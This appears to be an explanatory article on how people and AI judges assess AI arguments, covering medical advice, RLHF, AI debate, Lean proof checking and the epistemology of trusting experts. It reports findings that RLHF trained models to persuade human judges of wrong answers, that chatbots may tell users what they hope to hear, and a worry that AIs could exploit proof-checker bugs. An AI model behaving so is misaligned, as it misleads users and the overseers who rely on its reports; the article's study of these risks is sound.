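# How People Judge Arguments Produced by AI Systems

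## Who judges AI arguments, and what they judge

AI systems such as chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and readers have to decide whether those reasons make the answers worth believing. Research on how people decide this, and how often they get it right, comes from psychology, philosophy and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable as they grow more capable. In parts of mathematics and programming the decision is easy, because an AI can supply a formal proof that a computer checks step by step. Most questions people ask AI systems allow no such proof, so people have to weigh an argument, meaning premises offered in support of a conclusion.

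### One recommendation, three things to judge

Take a woman of 55 whose knee has hurt for months. A scan shows a worn, torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint, and a surgeon has offered to trim it in a keyhole operation (arthroscopic partial meniscectomy). She asks a chatbot whether to go ahead. It recommends physical therapy first and no operation for now, for these reasons:

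- In a trial that randomly gave 146 people either the real operation or a sham one, the real operation had not improved symptoms or function ten years later.
- Osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of the people who had the real operation and 70% of the others, and 12% against 4% had gone on to a knee replacement or a bone realignment.
- Over five years, exercise-based physical therapy did no worse than the operation.

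The woman is invented, but the reasons come from real sources. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) gives the ten-year figures, and the physical therapy result comes from *Effect of Physical Therapy vs Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy*, a follow-up of patients aged 45 to 70. The chatbot's text is an explanation because it gives reasons why an answer is right. The woman is the judge, the term researchers use for whoever decides whether to accept an AI's answer. In some experiments, the judge is another AI model.

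A reader of an AI's argument might be judging whether the answer is right, whether the reasons support it, or whether those reasons led the model to it. People often confuse these, but a model can give a right answer with reasons that don't support it, or give sound reasons that played no part in how it reached the answer.

Whether the answer is right depends on how her knee would fare with and without surgery, which she can't look up. Specialists don't fully agree about the operation. In KFF Health News' *Knee Pain?* (2026), Teppo Järvinen, one of the researchers behind the sham-surgery trial, doubts that anyone can defend the procedure, while Robert Brophy, who directs an orthopedic research center in St. Louis, says that "many patients do benefit." A committee of European and American orthopedic societies recommended trying physical therapy before surgery but still endorsed the operation.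 Advice to try physical therapy first is therefore fairly well supported, but advice never to operate would not be.

True reasons can still fail to support the answer. In BASK (2026), a statement responding to press coverage of the trial, the British Association for Surgery of the Knee pointed out that the researchers had deliberately excluded people whose tear came from an injury and people whose knee truly locks. Suppose the woman's pain began when she twisted her knee playing tennis, and she never mentioned it. Every sentence in the chatbot's explanation would still be true, but she would learn almost nothing about her own case from them. She could look up each citation, find it accurate and still miss the problem. Philosophers call this kind of support defeasible, meaning that it is good as it stands but new information can overturn it.

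The reasons also differ in strength, which is hard for an outsider to see. In a trial this small, 12% against 4% is roughly eight people against three. A patient also can't settle the dispute over who took part. Järvinen says his team chose the patients most likely to benefit, which would make the lack of benefit more informative. BASK cites 2014 correspondence, according to which 67 to 80% of the participants already had visible cartilage degeneration, which would have made a benefit less likely from the start.

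A model's explanation may also leave out where its answer came from. Perhaps the woman wrote that she was dreading the operation, and the model leaned toward what she wanted to hear and found trials to support it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) stresses that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the model produced its answer. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the working text they produce before they answer. It looks like a record of the process, but it too can omit something that influenced the result.

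How much this matters depends on what the judge can check. If the woman could verify that the trials exist, that they cover knees like hers and that no better evidence points the other way, it would hardly matter how the model reached its conclusion. She can probably verify some of that. For the rest, such as whether the model left out a contrary trial, she is relying on the model's testimony, so it matters a good deal whether its answer followed the evidence or her mood.

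### Judging an answer in order to act on it

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom use chatbots for at least one health-related reason. Among all adults, 22% use them for information about treatments and 15% for help in deciding whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure is weak evidence that the information is accurate, since an answer can feel helpful and be wrong, and the people rating it mostly have no way to find out.

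*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a suit that a Florida man filed against OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued over her death, which came after she tapered off her medication. These are allegations, but they show what a user could lose by accepting a bad argument.

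Zhang and colleagues propose that users ask for details and check them one at a time, rather than rely on how convincing an argument feels. A passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, a conference organizer may want to know whether an AI-made schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails that check at least one time in 50, however cleverly the AI argues. The organizer can repeat the random checks and calculate how strong the resulting evidence is. The woman considering the knee argument can look up whether a trial enrolled people of her age, but nobody can calculate how often that check would expose a bad recommendation.

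### Judging an answer in order to train a model

People also judge AI answers while developers are still building the system, and these judgments affect the answers it later gives. The best-known way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, people compare its answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developers use these choices to train another model, the reward model, to predict human preferences. Third, the developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

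RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the result, as with many mathematics problems, developers can reward correct answers directly. They also use AI models as judges in place of people, though the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models isn't public. Human preference still matters most where correctness is hard to specify, which includes many questions that people answer by weighing arguments.

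Preferring an answer is a weaker judgment than calling it correct. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong. A rater might have a few minutes to compare two replies to the woman with the knee, one citing three trials and the other offering vague reassurance. The rater reasonably picks the one with the trials, without knowing about the tennis injury. Over thousands of such comparisons, the training favors answers that look well supported to someone in a hurry.

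In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared the same kind of model before and after RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing people but not at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people approved wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test, though nobody had set out to make the model misleading. The models are old and the exact numbers may not carry over to current ones, but training that rewards human approval still creates an incentive to convince people even when the answer is wrong.

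A user who accepts a bad argument makes one bad decision, but a rater's mistake affects everyone who later uses the model, because the rating helps train it to produce more arguments of the same kind.

### When the AI knows more than its judge

This would be manageable if judges could reliably spot bad answers. There is some reason to hope they can, because telling a good answer from a bad one is usually far easier than writing a good one. The woman could not have assembled the evidence on knee surgery herself, but she can follow it when someone presents it to her.

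People can follow an argument without noticing what is missing from it, and they are more likely to miss something as the AI's knowledge outgrows theirs. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected advanced systems to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that aren't obvious. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. They also expected people to give such systems more consequential work in medicine, hiring and public policy, so errors would do more harm as they became harder to see. Later experiments are consistent with this concern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work on four games that pit a weaker overseer against a stronger system, in which every oversight method succeeded less often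 as the system grew stronger.

Much of the research on this problem compares two procedures. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that each side will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters assign that AI the right answer half the time and use the judges' results as a baseline for debate.

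Consultancy is closer to ordinary use, as Zhang and colleagues observe, since a user typically questions one model about one answer. These experiments can measure how well a person copes when that answer is wrong, but not how often answers are wrong in daily use, because the models in them, unlike ordinary chatbots, are instructed to defend a falsehood half the time.

So far, people seem to judge AI arguments poorly when nobody argues the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%) among those who went through a consultancy, in which the AI has no opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments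 in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

### Accepting more answers and telling them apart

That last finding depends on the difference between discrimination, which is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and accepting more answers overall. A judge who accepts every answer, right or wrong, misses no right answers but shows no discrimination.

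Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A judge who accepts them all is correct 80% of the time without evaluating any of them. A more careful judge accepts 60 of the 80 right answers (75%) and 5 of the 20 wrong ones (25%). She is correct in only 75 cases, but she is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, which is not true of the first judge. Her false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 8%, compared with 20% for the first judge.

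Now suppose the careful judge reads explanations along with the answers, and accepts 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rate has risen by 15 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so the explanations have only made her more willing to say yes. Her accuracy still rises from 75% to 84%, because most of the answers were right to begin with. Her false trust also rises, to 10%.

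Experimenters can guard against this by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that accepting everything scores 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did so with claims about COVID-19, and judges had to rely on the AI's arguments without seeing the underlying sources, much as most users do. (How sure a judge is of her verdicts is a further question, that of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which one is right.)

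### The call to study judges by experiment

The case for studying human judges in this way, as a part of AI safety, goes back to Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI. Their starting point was a plan to align AI systems, that is, to get them to do reliably what people want, by asking people a large number of questions about which actions or statements are better and training on the replies. They gave four reasons why people's direct answers might be unreliable:

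- People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favoring their own group, and a direct question tends to draw a quick intuitive reply where a slow, deliberate one would be better.
- They may lack the knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take detailed medicine and law, and some questions need more expertise than any one person has.
- They have limited capacity to work things out, especially in a short time. Designing the best transit system for a city is one of the paper's examples.
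- What counts as correct may be local. How much of a stranger's money one should return in a trust game varies between communities, and the wording of the question affects whether people can report their own community's norm.

Irving and Askell still thought that such cases have a right answer. They suggested defining it as the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe that state directly. As they conceded, it is also unclear how well the idea fits actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

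They argued that machine learning researchers could not find the weak points by working on machines alone, because those points lay in human psychology. They wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge arguments, whether the better judges can be identified, whether skill in one field carries over to another, and whether training helps. AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement of the paper, proposed all-human experiments, with people standing in for the AI debaters.

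The pair had already tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. One expert argued honestly, the other lied, and a layperson judged. In one debate the layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert hadn't corrected the mistake because they didn't know what the judge was thinking, so the pair let the judge ask questions in the next debate. Humans no longer need to stand in for AI debaters. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and collected 507 decisions from human judges.

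## Proof, argument and testimony as grounds for belief

A person who accepts an AI's claim may have a proof of it, have weighed an argument for it, or simply trust the AI to be right. Philosophers call the last case testimony, which means believing a claim on its source's word without checking the grounds. Any of the three can make a belief reasonable, or justified, though a justified belief can still be false. They differ in how much they leave the person to check and in how they fail.

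### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which every step follows a fixed rule. Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check one by hand, but the number of steps makes it a job for a computer. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean. They write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. If the kernel accepts every step, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

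On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that in a day, yet a day later the people who develop Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

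1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found that they match.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers working in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

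Nobody has to trust Claude or Alpöge to accept this result, because a valid proof is valid however anyone came by it.

People still have to trust the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, when AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work, though Breitner had not seen an AI do so unless asked. One safeguard is to run several checkers written by different programmers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to use a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Breitner wrote one of these, and it was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

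The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. He published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the check.

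### Whether the formal statement matches the question

A checker can show that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

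People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the theorem is true only because it covers no cases, and a checker will accept a very short proof of it.

A Lean expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. When the post appeared, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had also announced an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra, whose crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these definitions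 carefully, and considered the system's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This inference is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it does not prove that the statement is right.

In other cases, anyone who looks can see the mismatch. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result.

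The Riemann hypothesis was a better case for certification. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of it long before the proof existed, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program has a given property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

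The guarantee covers 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). This holds within a mathematical model that assumes the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that specifies how Linux behaves. The proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

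A proof covers every input within its stated limits, so it is stronger evidence than a test, which tries only some of them. But it may not answer the user's question. If someone asks an AI whether an image library is reliable, the AI might reply that the library is "formally verified." That could mean only that the library has been proved not to crash, which could be true even if it turned every photograph into a black rectangle.

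In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software formally verified. Keles says nobody needs to review the proofs themselves, but people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover. Anthropic proved facts about the compiled programs, so people don't need to trust the compiler. People must still validate the models of the processor and of Linux.

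Specialists can miss errors in a specification, the formal description of what a program should do. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications that researchers use to test AI. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the tasks, and CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them. Whether a specification is wrong can be debatable, because a task described in ordinary language can have several defensible formal readings.

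### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs would give people little reason to believe claims about programs. They held that a proof on paper doesn't make a theorem believable by itself. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, which tends to expose mistakes.

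In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists published contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. Opinion leaned toward the American result only after a third group reached it by another route.

The three argued that proofs about programs would never go through such a process, because they would be long and dull, and nobody would read them or build on them. They also objected that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification is itself informal, so no formal proof can cover it.

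Machine checking answers the first objection well, because a computer doesn't get bored. The topologists could have settled their dispute by formalizing both proofs, since a sound checker would have rejected at least one. The labor of formalizing proofs was once a serious obstacle. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. But in September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

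The objection about specifications still stands, as the CLEVER audit shows, but the social process has shifted from proofs to definitions. Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and over 100,000 definitions, and people find faults in a definition by trying to use it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, suggests that mathematicians value Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met. They can accept a stranger's proof because a computer has checked it, but they still have to agree with the stranger on the definitions.

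Checking a proof also doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true. Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of several AI models. The draft still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not itself prove, and it took some inputs from the Lean code. For a while, at least, mathematicians could justify believing the theorem much better than they could explain why it was true.

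For software, human judgment has also become a weaker alternative to formal proof. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding, partly because people no longer fully understand the programs their AI agents write. De Millo and his colleagues could compare an unreadable proof with a program that someone had at least written and knew well, but when an AI agent writes the program, there may be nobody who has read it either.

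### Arguments and their defeaters

When no proof is available, people have to weigh an argument. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so new information can undermine it only by showing that a premise is false. Most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine the conclusion even if every premise is true.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting, and his *Knowledge and Justification* (1974) made the terms popular. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion in this case, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose a wall looks red, so you conclude that it is red. If the painter tells you she painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you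 notice a red lamp shining on it, you have an undercutting one, because the wall would look red whatever its color.

The woman with the painful knee could meet either kind. A new trial in which people with knees like hers did better after surgery would rebut her chatbot's recommendation of physical therapy. If her tear came from the tennis match, the sham-surgery trial's exclusion of such injuries would undercut the recommendation. She would then have less reason to rule out surgery, but still no reason to think it is the right choice.

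Someone can also defeat a defeater, as Järvinen tries to do by claiming that his trial enrolled the patients most likely to benefit. Whether he succeeds in the woman's case depends on whether he is right about who benefits, which surgeons dispute.

Undercutting defeaters are a particular problem for judges of AI arguments, because checking the premises doesn't reveal them. A judge has to ask what else would need to be true for the premises to support the conclusion. She can put that question to the AI, but if it left something out the first time, it may do so again. (Which questions are worth asking depends on standards for a good argument, a subject with a long literature of its own.)

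### How much a proof could settle

The claim that most questions people ask AI can be settled only by argument rests on several premises:

1. A formal proof can bear on a question only after someone has translated the question into a formal statement.
2. The proof then answers the original question only if the translation captures what the asker meant and the axioms are true of the thing she asked about.
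3. Most questions people put to AI concern things such as their health, their work, other people or public affairs. The answers depend on observations and on terms such as "safe" or "worth it" that have no agreed formal definition.
4. No derivation from axioms can establish what somebody observed, or decide what a vague term should mean.
5. So a proof can settle at most a part of these questions. For the rest, a person has to look for herself or weigh an argument, and looking is often impossible.

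The first two premises follow from what a formal proof is, and the software examples support them. The third is a claim about how people use AI, and it could become less true. An objector can point out that people keep formalizing things that once seemed impractical to formalize. Hales recounts that in September 2025 an AI formalized the prime number theorem but needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, a researcher reported that AI had formalized large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks. By May, a group at Meta had formalized much of 26 textbooks. Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September, and one new project aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

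That record is a good reason not to set a fixed limit on what proof can do. Questions about scheduling, tax calculations or whether a program leaks data could become provable as people write better specifications. But the milestones all come from mathematics, where the fourth premise doesn't apply because no answer depends on observation. Some software is also hard to specify. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine or a database should do, but a good seat or interface depends on guidelines, users' demands and taste.

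Someone could formalize the knee argument by adding the premise that no one of the woman's age with a worn, torn meniscus does better with surgery than without it. The conclusion that surgery won't help her would then follow in a step or two, and any proof checker would accept it. Every doubt about the trial and about the tennis injury would now be a doubt about the new premise. Formalizing a non-mathematical argument like this one would still be useful, because it would expose a hidden assumption that a judge could question, but it wouldn't settle whether she should have the operation.

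Even within mathematics, some of the people who know Lean best are cautious about formalizing everything. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with the goal and are generally optimistic about AI's part in it, but they fear that a rushed, badly done effort would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

### Taking the AI's word

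People who follow an argument usually still take some of its premises on trust. The woman, for example, trusts the chatbot not to have left out a trial with contrary results.

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layperson has good reasons to think that the expert does. Hardwig argued that the layperson then has good reasons for the belief too, even though she doesn't have the expert's evidence and might not understand it. It can be more rational for her to defer than to think the question through herself, because her own thinking would be less well informed.

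Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper on the lifetimes of certain subatomic particles that had 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. If knowing a result required personally having all the evidence for it, nobody would know this paper's result. Similarly, people who ran the checkers believe the Riemann hypothesis because of its proof, although they rely on others to have vetted the formal statement. Almost everyone else believes the theorem on the testimony of the people who ran the checkers.

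To extend Hardwig's reasoning to an AI, a judge needs good reasons to think that the AI has good reasons, or at least that whatever process produced its answer tends to produce true ones. Its confident tone is no such reason. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is useful here, because Goldman asked what evidence a novice could have for trusting one expert over another when the two disagree and she can't judge the subject herself. He considered five kinds:

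- the arguments the experts give, including their replies to each other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to assess them, including credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can help a novice decide what to believe. In direct justification, the novice comes to believe the conclusion because she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. In indirect justification, she can't assess the premises, but she notices that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. She takes this as a sign that the first expert knows more, and therefore as a reason to believe that expert's conclusion.

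An AI will produce as much argument as anyone asks for, so it offers plenty of material for direct justification, and the judge benefits wherever she can check it. Indirect justification works much less well, because a chatbot answers objections quickly whether it is right or wrong, while a person who can do so has often spent years on the subject. Wen and colleagues also found that training on human approval made a model more convincing but no better at its tasks, which is a further reason for caution. Goldman had already worried that a smooth debating style could mislead novices about human experts.

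A judge can easily get agreement by putting the same question to a second model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier the second model is to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 20% when it is wrong. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4.75. If both models learned from much the same text, the second might still agree 95% of the time when the first is right but also repeat its mistakes 80% of the time. Its agreement would then multiply the odds by only about 1.2. In Goldman's extreme case, followers believe whatever their guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. The woman would do better to look up the recommendation of the European and American orthopedic societies, because their members reached it without her chatbot.

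Benchmark scores and independent evaluations are the closest things an AI has to credentials. They can provide real evidence that a model does well on medical questions in general, but they can't show whether it has understood a particular patient's knee. They are also only as reliable as the people who set the questions, and the CLEVER audit found reason to doubt half of one benchmark's specifications.

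Unlike a surgeon, a chatbot earns no fee for an operation, but its developer benefits when users like its answers, and training on their approval can bias it toward telling them what they hope to hear. A novice can test for this bias more easily in an AI than in a human expert. The woman can open a new conversation, describe the same knee and write as if she were eager for surgery, whereas a surgeon would remember her first visit. If the chatbot's advice changes with her tone, she has some evidence of this bias.

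Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust the expert. A novice can check some predictions that she couldn't have made herself. She can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, for instance, but she can see whether it happens when the expert said it would. Researchers can build a track record for an AI faster than for any person, by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. An individual user sees far less. A woman deciding how to treat her knee makes that decision once and will never find out how the other choice would have turned out. By the time she has formed a view of one model, its developer may have replaced it.

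Unlike Goldman's novice, most users also have no second expert arguing the other side. Debate between two AI systems would supply one.

### Checking part of an argument

A judge can also check part of what an AI tells her and take the rest on trust. Zhang and colleagues try to make this rigorous by having a user ask for details and test them one at a time. They borrow the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and can reach a reliable verdict on an answer it could not find alone. The classical version assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues allow for a human who does.

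Their guarantee depends on two bounds for each round of checking. The first, q, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly. The second, c, is the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails the round if she makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim survives the round is therefore at most

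1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose a person carries out checks correctly at least 90% of the time, and a correct check lets through a false claim at most one time in three. In the worst case, a false claim also passes every check she gets wrong, so the chance that it passes is at most 1 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.4.

The judge can reduce the 40% chance of missing a false claim by repeating the process and rejecting the claim as soon as it fails a check. With five independent rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the judge decides in advance how much risk she will accept and stops once enough checks have passed. If she wants a risk of 1% or less, she needs a sixth round, because 0.4⁵ is slightly above 1%.

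More rounds also give a true claim more chances to fail, since the judge may make a mistake in a check or the AI may answer a fair question badly. Even if the AI always answers adequately, a judge who does each check correctly 90% of the time is only guaranteed to pass a true claim through five rounds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The actual probability could be higher because a true claim may pass a check despite the judge's mistake. A reviewer who wants to avoid both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones may do better by making each check easier than by adding more checks.

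The 1% figure is wrong if the errors are correlated. Suppose the 40% is an average over many false claims, and the judge consistently misses some of them. The table gives the share of false claims that survive under three patterns of error, all of which leave 40% after one round.

| Pattern of error | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every false claim has a 40% chance of passing each check, independently | 40% | 16% | 1% |
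| 20% of false claims always pass; the rest have a 25% chance each time | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% of false claims always pass; the rest never do | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the last two rows, the first check mostly removes claims that the judge can catch. The remaining claims are increasingly ones she can't catch, so she learns little from further checks. The woman could look up five of the chatbot's citations and find them all accurate, but none of those checks could reveal a trial that the chatbot left out.

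Zhang and colleagues require the bounds to hold in every round, whatever happened earlier and however the AI adapts its answers, but they don't assume that rounds are independent. An average success rate can't supply such a bound, because a judge who misses 40% of false claims on average might miss nearly all of those that have already fooled her once. Random selection can supply the bound for q, because an organizer who keeps drawing at random from a complete list of a schedule's requirements has the same chance of hitting a conflict each time. Random selection doesn't remove the organizer's blind spots, which affect c.

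Random checking can also be slow. With 100 requirements, only one of which may fail, an organizer who checks correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Following up on suspicious details may find a conflict sooner, but it has no guaranteed chance of success. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the two, though only the random checks then count toward the guarantee. In the earlier example, if the judge used her reliable check with probability one half in each round and followed her hunches otherwise, she would need 13 rounds instead of 6 to reach a 1% risk.

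Splitting a job into small checks can still be worthwhile if the whole job is too demanding. In one example, a person verifies a matrix multiplication either by redoing it or by running five quick randomized tests that take the same total effort. Redoing it would expose any error if the person made no slips, but because the person might slip, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 6.2%. With the five tests, it is at most 3.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

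Zhang and colleagues also tested one AI model questioning another without prescribed checks, so that none of the guarantees apply. On a set of difficult science questions, the verifying model accepted, unchanged, 7 of the answering model's 47 wrong initial answers and 101 of its 151 right ones. On a harder set, with the same two models, the verifier no longer accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. It accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. One possible explanation is that it lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

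## The standards for a good argument

Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should, offers several standards for a good argument. Some help a judge take a single argument apart, and others help her assess a whole exchange. To compare them, suppose the chatbot gives the woman with the painful knee a shorter version of its advice:

> You should probably try physical therapy before considering surgery. In one trial, surgery worked no better than a sham operation after ten years. In another, physical therapy did no worse than surgery over five years.

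### Toulmin's layout

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that the usual division into premises and conclusion is too coarse. He distinguished six parts instead. *The Toulmin pattern*, a page from the British government's defense laboratory (Dstl), briefly defines them. The claim is the conclusion, which in this example is that she should try physical therapy before considering surgery. The data are the facts behind the claim, here the results of the two trials. The qualifier, here "probably," shows how strongly the data support the claim.

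The chatbot leaves out the other three parts, which a reader could fill in like this:

- The warrant is a rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. If an operation does no better than a sham or physical therapy in good trials, patients like those in the trials should start with therapy.
- The backing gives the warrant its authority. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and a sham operation separates the effect of surgery from the effect of expecting to get better.
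- The rebuttal consists of the circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply. Her tear came from an injury, for example, or her knee truly locks.

Arguers generally leave the warrant implicit, as Spinuzzi observes in notes on the book. A reader who checks only what the chatbot wrote will therefore usually check the data but not the warrant. The tennis injury belongs under what Toulmin calls the rebuttal, which works like an undercutting defeater despite its name. A reader can also treat any of the six parts as a claim and ask what supports it.

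Toulmin's layout helps a layperson find the missing parts of an argument, but not judge how good each part has to be. Toulmin thought this depended on the field. A statute can back a warrant in law and a clinical trial can back one in medicine, so she may notice that an argument lacks backing without knowing what would be enough.

### Govier's three tests

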